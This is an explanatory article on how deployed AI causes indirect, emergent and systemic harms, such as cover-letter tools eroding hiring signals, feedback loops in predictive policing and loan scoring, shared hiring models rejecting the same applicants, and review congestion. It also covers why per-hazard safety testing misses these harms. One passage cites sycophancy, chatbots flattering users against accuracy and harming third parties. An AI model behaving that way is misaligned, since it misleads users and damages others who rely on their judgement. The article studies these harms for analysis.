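# Second-order and emergent harms of deployed AI: why safety tests miss them and how they can be measured

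## What are second-order and emergent harms?

Second-order and emergent harms of artificial intelligence (AI) arise when people and organisations change their behaviour in response to an AI system, or when many acceptable outputs combine to produce an outcome nobody wanted. Nobody can trace these harms to a single bad output. Researchers most often call them "systemic" or "structural" risks, and usually contrast them with the more familiar harms caused by one wrong or dangerous answer. A tool that writes job applications can cause both kinds of harm.

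Suppose a job seeker asks such a tool for a cover letter, and the letter says she has a certificate that she does not have. The employer hires her partly because of the certificate, then finds out and dismisses her. One sentence written by the tool has harmed them both, and a careful reader could have caught it by checking the letter against her CV.

Now suppose the tool makes no mistakes, so that every letter is true, fluent and tailored to the job. Before such tools existed, tailoring a letter took time, and applicants who suited a job were more willing to spend it, so employers could learn from the effort behind a letter as well as from its content. The economist Michael Spence described signals of this kind in 1973, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies his model to freelance coding jobs. Abler workers find it easier to tailor a proposal, so they put in more effort,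 and employers reasonably treat a well-tailored proposal as a sign of ability. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it is no longer much of a sign. Employers then rely on something else, and a good applicant with a short work history loses the one way she had to stand out. In this example, employers might turn to software that ranks applicants automatically. On the online job platform studied in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), they gave more weight to workers' past records, which also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

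### The terms

A harm is a loss to a person, a group or an institution, such as injury, lost income, lost skill or lost access. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. The letter tool's tendency to invent certificates is a hazard from the day of release, but it causes harm only when somebody acts on an invented certificate. Databases of AI incidents rely on this distinction, and their standard vocabulary already includes indirect harms. The definition of an incident in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers events in which an AI system leads to harm "directly or indirectly", and it lists reputational, economic and environmental damage as well as physical injury.

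First-order harm is harm that an AI system's output or action causes directly, like the dismissal over the false certificate. Second-order harm arises from how people, organisations or other systems respond to that output or action. If employers reacted differently to the flood of good letters, the harm would be different even if the letters were identical. The person harmed may never have used the system. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes it less accurate. Users of sycophantic systems become surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, which harms the other person involved.

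Emergent harm comes from interactions among parts, so testing each part alone does not reveal it. If one letter in an employer's pile of fifty is AI-written, little changes, but if all fifty are, the pile becomes nearly useless to the employer, and reading any single letter would not show this. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same argument about groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It argues that a system can behave unsafely even when every component is compliant, because of the incentives the components face and which components influence which others.

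Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people or events that no single case stands out. An applicant who hears nothing back cannot know whether she would have had an interview in 2021. This makes the harm hard to measure and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of recorded AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. It points out that damage to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes falls on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account.

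Systemic harm is harm to a market, a profession, an institution or a shared resource, and not only to the user. In the example, the labour market is harmed because it matches people to jobs less well. Policy documents also use "systemic" in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which it defines as risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. It adds that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risks" to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

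The job-market story is second-order, emergent, diffuse and systemic all at once, so it is a poor guide to how these terms differ. They describe, respectively, the route a harm takes, whether it depends on interaction, how thinly it is spread and what it damages. A harm can fit some of these terms without fitting the others. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, according to the incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. That harm was systemic because it damaged an institution, the press, but it was hardly diffuse, since anyone could name the outlets and count their lost readers. When a sycophantic chatbot sides with a user against a friend, the harm to the friend is second-order but not emergent, because one user and one conversation are enough to cause it.

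Second-order harms can be foreseeable. An economist who knew Spence's model could have predicted, before anyone released a letter-writing tool, that letters would stop separating strong applicants from weak ones once they took no effort to write. Emergent harms may be sudden as well as gradual. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) lists cascades, in which behaviour spreads through a whole population of agents, among the dynamics that individually well-behaved agents might produce. However, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which surveyed 177,000 tools that agents can call, judged that the structural risks of agents were still mostly theoretical.

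### Why accidents and misuse leave these harms out

For some years, people who worked on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this division a prevailing approach in the field but thought it missed a great deal.

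They object that both halves cover only the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or the system misbehaved. Remedies then target that step too, through more careful engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. The job market example has no such step, because nobody misused the letter tool and it did what its makers intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the origins of the First World War as an illustration. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis into a general war that many participants regarded as defensive. The trains worked as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case shows what such a harm could look like but does not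 prove that one occurred. It does show that an indirect harm, which arises from how several parties' plans interact, can be sudden and large.

On this account, the perspectives differ in the change people imagine. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or less access, while someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from situations in which changing any single agent would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

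*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, turns this into something close to a test. It defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls. The cover letters meet this definition, because the harm would continue if one applicant spent an evening writing her own letter, and applicants would switch to another tool if one were withdrawn. The false certificate does not, because a single correction would have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks outside their paper, on the ground that such risks often call for new norms or institutions. That choice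 is part of the wider dispute over what safety work should cover.

"Structural" and "second-order" are not synonyms, though writers often treat them as if they were. Structural influence runs in two directions, and only the first leads to second-order harm. In the first, AI changes the situation in which people act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helps states track missiles and submarines that were once safely hidden, a government in a crisis may feel pressed to escalate first, and a war could follow in which no AI weapon takes part. In the second, the situation changes how people build and run AI. This can lead to first-order harm, as when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent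 the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps the two directions and adds a third class. Antecedent structural causes are conditions that exist before the AI system causes harm, such as the norm of open release in software, which can spread a flawed model widely before anyone has tested it properly. Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology, and Kilian's main example is the effect of social media algorithms on political opinion. Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which each reaction feeds the next, as when companies rush to release models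 because rivals do, governments invest because rival governments do, and each race speeds up the other. A loop could also form in the job market if employers screen applications with software, applicants use AI to write for that software, and employers respond by screening harder.

The third class is a useful addition because a one-off shift in a market and a self-reinforcing one call for different responses. The borders between the classes are less clear. Kilian admits to "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others across the categories, and lists the use of AI to design a bioweapon as an example of an AI system cause, though most people would call it misuse. The evidence is also uneven. Kilian supports the claim that social media contributed to the results of the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election largely by saying that many people believe it.

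### Does "structural" mean anything definite?

Much of this vocabulary took shape on two online forums. In a post there, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) broadly accept the 2019 argument but treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, not a list of risks. The Uber crash is partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. A flood of machine-written misinformation involves malice, but also researchers whose reputations depend on publishing the models behind it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They note that one could reserve the word for cases where structural causes are especially important, but that this category would have vague boundaries. Clarke later called the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing in the comments, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence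 or incentives, often all three, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" about incentives.

A later forum post, *What we're missing*, defines structural risks as those where harm accumulates from many events and no individual actor or action is to blame. The 2019 account did not require that no one be to blame, so the two definitions classify the Uber crash differently. Incentives clearly contributed to the crash, which fits the 2019 account, but specific engineers disabled a brake, which rules it out under the later definition.

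People also disagreed about blame when Krueger (2023) attacked the older pair of terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Krueger argued that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, that "misuse" suggests a villain, and that neither describes a company which releases a product carelessly because care is expensive. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in a reply. Rohin Shah, the first author of the later DeepMind paper, answered that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as though no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought structural risk was often the better description, because talk of accidents leads people to suppose that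 developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Another commenter defended the old distinction because accidents and misuse have different remedies. Better safety protocols prevent accidental shootings, and legislation and security may prevent deliberate ones, but neither approach does much about guns in war.

The objection seems right. "Structural" does not work as a category for sorting and counting risks, and estimates of how much AI risk is structural deserve little trust. But we can still ask the question behind the word, which is whether the harm would have happened even if any one person or system had behaved differently. The answer can be a matter of degree, and people can give it case by case without settling where the category ends. If the harm would have happened anyway, a developer will not prevent it by inspecting a model's outputs one at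 a time and correcting each bad one.

### Benefits, losses and the choice of baseline

People's responses to a technology can also do good. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that the structural perspective opens up a new category of possible benefits, and *What we're missing* concedes that petroleum, its standard example of structural harm, may prove a net gain for humanity despite rising seas and polluted cities. In the job market, a skilled programmer who writes poor cover letters may benefit when letters no longer count. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without letters as a signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total surplus of workers and employers fell by only about 1%.

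Harm is a loss to somebody, so the strong applicants are harmed whether or not others gain as much, even though a figure like that 1% could suggest that little happened. The gains matter when judging the system as a whole, which requires counting both gains and losses.

Both columns depend on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. An applicant who fails to find work in a bad year has not been harmed by AI if she would have failed anyway. But "without the system" can mean several things. The letter-writing tool that Cui and colleagues studied reached freelancers on April 19, 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and any freelancer willing to pay $20 a month could already use it to write similar letters. The effect of adding the tool therefore differs from the effect of AI-written letters in general, and a study of the first may find little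 even if the second is large.

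## How can many acceptable outputs add up to harm?

Outputs that would each pass inspection can add up to harm in at least four ways. A small risk becomes large when it is repeated many times. A system's outputs change the data that later shape it. Many institutions rely on the same model and make the same mistakes. Outputs arrive faster than people can check them. All four are simple enough to quantify.

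### Accumulation

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm in any one conversation, and a user has ten conversations with it every day. If the conversations are independent, the user's chance of having no harmful conversations in a year is 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 69%, which leaves about a 31% chance of at least one. The general formula for the chance of at least one harmful conversation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per conversation and n is the number of conversations. A million such users would have about 1,000 harmful conversations every day.

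The 31% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that a tenth of users are vulnerable and face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per conversation, while the rest face none. The number of harmful conversations stays the same, but now 97% of the vulnerable users are harmed within the year, which is just under 10% of all users instead of 31%. An average rate per conversation cannot distinguish these two situations, although one calls for a safer product and the other for finding and protecting a particular group.

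One conversation in 10,000 does go wrong here, so the rate looks acceptable but not every output is. Harm can also accumulate without any bad output. An email assistant might make messages slightly longer, so that each takes ten more seconds to read. Nobody would report that as a fault, but in a company of 10,000 people who each receive 40 such messages a day, it would add about 1,100 hours of reading daily. Whether the company loses overall depends on how much time the senders save. To find out, somebody would first have to measure the ten seconds, and no single reader has a reason to do that.

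### Feedback

Unlike in these examples, the world often changes from one use to the next, because people act on a system's outputs and developers then train the next version on the results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models this process mathematically and calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that judges a borrower to be risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

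Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use brings about:

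PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The difficulty is that θ appears twice. Adjusting the model to reduce its errors also changes the cases on which it will make errors.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data gives the same model. A model can meet one condition without meeting the other, as shown by a simple example from the paper, adapted here to loan decisions with invented figures. Without any scoring, 70% of applicants with a certain mark on their file would default, as would 30% of those without it. The bank predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for marked applicants and 50% minus θ for the others. The interest rates it then sets raise the true default rate of marked applicants by a fifth of θ and lower that of the others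 by the same amount.

Trained on the old data, the model estimates θ at 20 percentage points and predicts that 70% of marked applicants will default. Once it is in use, 74% do. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it exactly matches the outcome. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, yet the bank's pricing causes one in fifteen of the defaults among marked applicants. Unmarked applicants gain by the same amount, since their default rate falls from 30% to 25%.

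The optimal model predicts that 83% of marked applicants will default, but only 77% then do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, because extreme scores push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict. If μ is the original 20-point gap and ε is the strength of the feedback (here one fifth), the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The two are equal only if there is no feedback. "Optimal" here means optimal for the forecaster, since performative risk does not include what a default costs the borrower.

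Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model, at a steady rate, if ε < γ/β. The symbols mean the following:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is the "earth mover's distance", the least effort it would take to reshape one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
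- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below one, the distance keeps shrinking. In the loan example, θ moves from 20 to 24 to 24.8 on its way to 25, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining gap. If the number is one or more, the distance is no longer guaranteed to shrink, and retraining may cycle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 1 when the model predicts less than a half and always 0 otherwise, so successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

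The condition is hard to check in practice because, to estimate ε for a real product, a developer would have to deploy different models and compare what people do. The theory also assumes that a model has the same effect whenever it is in use, which fits poorly when people take months to adapt.

Later research has mostly looked for better ways to reach stability. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions of the model as well as the current one. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes variants that limit how much the model can change between rounds. But a system may stabilize in a bad state. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak enough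 relative to γ, whereas *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models end up at the model with the highest performative risk.

### When records exist only where the system looks

Feedback does more damage when a system's decisions also determine what gets recorded. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse software that sends police patrols where the most crime has been recorded. They model the software as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts.

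In a hypothetical example, East and West have equal crime, but the records start with six crimes in East and four in West. An urn represents these records with six red balls for East and four black balls for West. Each morning, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime, which is equally likely in either district, she adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day because no officer is there to see them.

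Collecting more data does not correct the imbalance in the starting records. The share of patrols that go to East settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts, six and four. East's share averages 60% across runs, however long they last, and in about one run in four West ends up with more than half of the patrols. If an officer instead chose her district by tossing a fair coin, she would soon find that crime is equal in the two districts.

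The result is more extreme when crime rates differ between districts. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to one district turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the other 11%, the process eventually sends every patrol to the second. They also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the area with more drug use 56.7% of the time, but in the simulation that area's share rose to 100%.

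Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the paper's formula allocates about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland area, which is close to the right share. That result assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they do not.

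The proposed remedy is simple: if patrols visit a district 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program then in use in Los Angeles and elsewhere, filtering the inputs this way made patrol shares fluctuate around the correct values, though with a good deal of noise. These results come from simulated districts and a system that only counts incidents, so they show that such a feedback loop can form, not that one has formed in a particular city. Within the simulation, each patrol is a reasonable response to the records.

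### Monoculture

Monoculture connects different institutions, rather than connecting one system to its own past as feedback does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Later papers extend it to similar algorithms, such as those trained on the same data.

If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and see the same application, they reject the same people, so one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by every employer. An auditor who checked any one employer would measure a 10% error rate in both cases.

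Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the harm from shared hiring algorithms by the total quality of the people hired. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human reviewer or buy a ranking from a vendor that would sell its rival the same one. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if both kept their human reviewers. The result resembles a paradox from traffic planning, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower.

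The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its own second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates available.

In an invented example, two firms hire one after the other from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's human reviewer gets the order right half the time and otherwise ranks at random, so the reviewer puts her first two times in three. An algorithm that gets the order right 70% of the time, and otherwise also ranks at random, puts her first 80% of the time. If both firms use their own reviewers, the first firm misses her a third of the time, but the second firm's reviewer ranks the remaining two candidates independently and then picks her three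 times in four. One of the firms hires her about 92% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the first firm misses her only 20% of the time, but the second firm relies on the same faulty ranking and hires her in only half of those cases. The chance that one of them hires her is therefore lower, at 90%. Yet if one firm went back to its own reviewer while the other kept the algorithm, its own chance of hiring her would fall from 45% to 41%.

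The loss is small in this example, and it disappears once the algorithm puts her first more than five times in six. The theorem guarantees that such cases exist but does not show that they are common or serious. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

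Total quality, however, does not show who bears the mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define the rate of systemic failure as the share of people whom every decision-maker fails. Because this rate is higher when the individual systems fail more often, they divide it by the product of the systems' separate failure rates. A result of 1 means that failures coincide about as often as they would by chance. For the ten employers, the result is 1 if their errors are independent and a billion if they share a model.

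They then tested whether shared components cause shared failures. Models trained on the same credit or census records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In image tasks, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a common base, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

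Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the same idea to commercial products. They built a "failure matrix", with a row for each person or case, a column for each system and a 1 wherever a system fails. They then compared the share of rows that contain only 1s with the share that independent errors would produce. On one set of spoken commands, three speech services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed to recognise 12.9% of the commands, compared with about 2.7% if their errors had been independent. All eleven datasets showed an excess of this kind, and improvements to individual products did not remove it. When one product improved, on average only 10% of its gains were on cases that both of its competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed.

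Failures can coincide more often than independence predicts even when systems share no components, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose ten employers share nothing, never misread conventional CVs, and each independently misread 20% of unusual ones. If half of the qualified applicants have unusual CVs, each employer has an error rate of 10%, and all ten reject about one qualified applicant in 20 million. That is 512 times the rate expected if every applicant had an independent 10% chance of being misread by each employer. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, reasoning that what is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. That is reasonable for describing what people experience, but it means the ratio alone cannot show why failures coincide.

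### Do hiring systems reject the same people?

The best evidence from real hiring comes from a system that is not a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. The company's software scores applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had turned people down independently at the average rate of 42%, about 3% would have received no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, also more than independence predicts.

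Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 of these applicants with 495 of its models to see whether they could have succeeded elsewhere. Every applicant passed at least 52, but people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the simulated applicants applied only to jobs somewhat like the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

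The researchers compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections coincided no more than chance predicts. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applications were designed to be equally appealing, which left employers few differences in quality to agree about, while pymetrics scored real people who did differ. Some of the excess in coinciding rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore reflect real differences between applicants rather than the effect of a shared vendor. Still, the same game results feed into every score for up to 330 days, so one bad session can hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

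For language models, the evidence comes from simulations. An employer that chooses a different model from its competitors may not avoid monoculture, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that if employers all upgrade to the most accurate models, their errors will become less independent.

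Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms made unrelated choices, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. However, the firms all used the same job description, so an applicant who was wrong for one firm was wrong for all, and an unknown share of that 20% were rejected correctly.

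In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) partly separate agreement based on merit from agreement based on prejudice. They gave ten openly available models pairs of candidate profiles for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which candidate to call for interview, varying the race, gender and age that one of the profiles suggested. They tested both the base version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained version, which has been trained further to be a useful assistant. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference had been random, about 1% of candidates would have met that definition, but 5.6% did among base models and 17.3% among post-trained models.

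Most of that increase came from models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what employers want. This agreement raised the correlation between models by 0.38, while agreement about demographics raised it by only 0.09. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, who had an exclusion rate of 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. Because most of the models shared this bias, an older applicant who applied elsewhere would likely face it again. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor and were given short structured profiles instead of real CVs, so the percentages may not apply to the products that employers buy.

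### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual objection to monoculture fails because being rejected by every model is not the same as being unemployed. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work however employers choose. The ten-employer calculation assumes that everyone above a fixed pass mark gets hired, which implies that there are more jobs when employers use different algorithms. They also don't think that monoculture must be worse for disadvantaged groups, since that depends on how biased the algorithms are, and a single algorithm may be easier to inspect and correct.

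Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent assessments provide more information than one, and if decision-makers in a market all rely on a single algorithm, they may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate without learning about others. A vendor could address this by combining many different algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is feasible.

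Their argument about numbers seems right for hiring, but not everywhere. A speech service that understands one more accent takes nothing away from other users, so the ten-employer calculation applies in full. Even where places are limited, it matters whether the same people lose each time. Suppose the 90 jobs reopen every year. If employers share one ranking that never changes, the same ten people are out of work for a decade. Independent rankings would spread those hundred years of unemployment over many more people. Most of us would think the first outcome worse, although the unemployment rate is the same. How concentrated the losses are in practice depends on how often vendors change their algorithms, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms do so regularly.

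### Congestion

Like jobs, reviewers' time is limited. Language models have made applications, code and reports easier to produce, but people still have to check them. In the pymetrics records, each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, which Bommasani and colleagues consider too many for people to review. A recruiter spending three minutes on each would need three full working weeks. The records end in December 2022, so the overload began before most applicants had chatbots to write their applications.

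Queueing theory explains why a modest increase in workload can cause a large delay. For example, suppose one person can screen an average of 50 bug reports a day for a software project. If reports arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(50 − a) days, where a is the average number that arrive each day.

| Reports arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number in hand |
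|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 days | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 days | 9 |
| 48 | 0.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 60 | no limit | grows by 10 a day |

When reports rise by a fifth, from 40 a day to 48, the delay becomes five times as long. At 48 a day, one more daily report doubles the number of reports waiting or being processed. Whoever sends that report bears almost none of the added delay, which falls on everyone else in the queue. Above 50 a day, the wait keeps growing. After 100 days at 60 a day, 1,000 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 days for its turn.

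Besides causing delay, extra reports can reduce the number of bugs the screener confirms. Suppose the original 40 daily reports included 20 genuine bugs, and she confirmed them all. AI tools now add 20 reports a day, of which two are genuine. A one in ten chance of finding a real bug is a good reason to send a report. But she can check only 50 of the 60 reports that now arrive each day. If she picks them at random, she confirms about 18 bugs a day, two fewer than before, even though the number of genuine reports has risen to 22.

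She could cut her time per report from 9.6 minutes to 8, but she would miss more. She could accept reports only from people she already knows, which shuts out newcomers, much as employers who stop trusting cover letters rely on work histories instead. Or she could let software do the screening. If AI makes reports easier to check as quickly as it makes them easier to write, the queue does not have to form, and this is the best reason to doubt that congestion will last.

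An automatic screener can clear a backlog of AI-written reports, but it helps only if it catches the errors in them. Kim and colleagues used language models to grade the answers of other models and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The overstatement was especially large when both models came from the same company. A screener can therefore let through the errors it shares with the tools that wrote the reports.

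## Why does testing one hazard at a time miss these effects?

Developers usually check an AI system before release by listing the ways it could cause harm and testing it for each one. This works well for hazards a tester can recognise in a single answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, but badly for harms that depend on how thousands of people respond to answers that are individually fine.

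### The standard procedure

AI companies borrowed the procedure from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts its stages from an international standard for risk management. For the cover-letter tool, they might look like this:

1. The developer decides what the review will cover and how much risk is acceptable, for example one false claim in 1,000 letters.
2. The team lists hazards. The tool might invent a certificate, reveal another user's personal details or write weaker letters for applicants with foreign names.
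3. For each hazard, the team estimates how severe the harm would be and how often it would occur.
4. Testers generate letters from several thousand CVs, count the failures of each kind and compare the counts with the limits.
5. Where the tool exceeds a limit, engineers add a safeguard, such as a filter that checks each letter against the CV, and the testers try again.
6. Once the tool is within every limit, the developer releases it.

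Engineers have long used a version of one-hazard-at-a-time testing called failure mode and effects analysis. For each part of a machine, they write down how it could fail and what would happen next. Many then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to notice, and multiply the scores. A brake hose that scores 9, 2 and 4 gets 72, so it would receive attention before a dashboard lamp that scores 3, 5 and 2 and gets 30. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings, where engineers treated the sum of such checks as an assessment of the whole process.

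The most common AI test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might use a list of harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. In red teaming, people or programs play the part of an attacker and change tactics based on how the system responds. Many companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a commitment to add stricter security, deployment controls and live monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

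Testing one hazard at a time has several advantages. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model and compare the results, and a written list of hazards makes it easier to assign someone to fix each one. Setting a threshold lets a company decide how it will respond before a launch date is at stake. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. But companies can change these commitments, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed the earlier thresholds. Checking outputs is still the right approach where one output is enough to cause the harm.

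AI tests often skip the third step, estimating severity and likelihood. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on a pass rate. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

A pass rate also leaves out how many people are exposed. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to US teenagers in distress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt with injury. But they put the potential harm about 14 times higher from GPT-5.6 Sol than from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because they estimated that ChatGPT reaches far more teenagers. That figure is rough because the estimates of reach are approximate.

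### What the procedure takes for granted

Even if the letter tool stays within every limit, its letters make it harder for employers to tell applicants apart, and the developer would not have learned this from any of the six steps.

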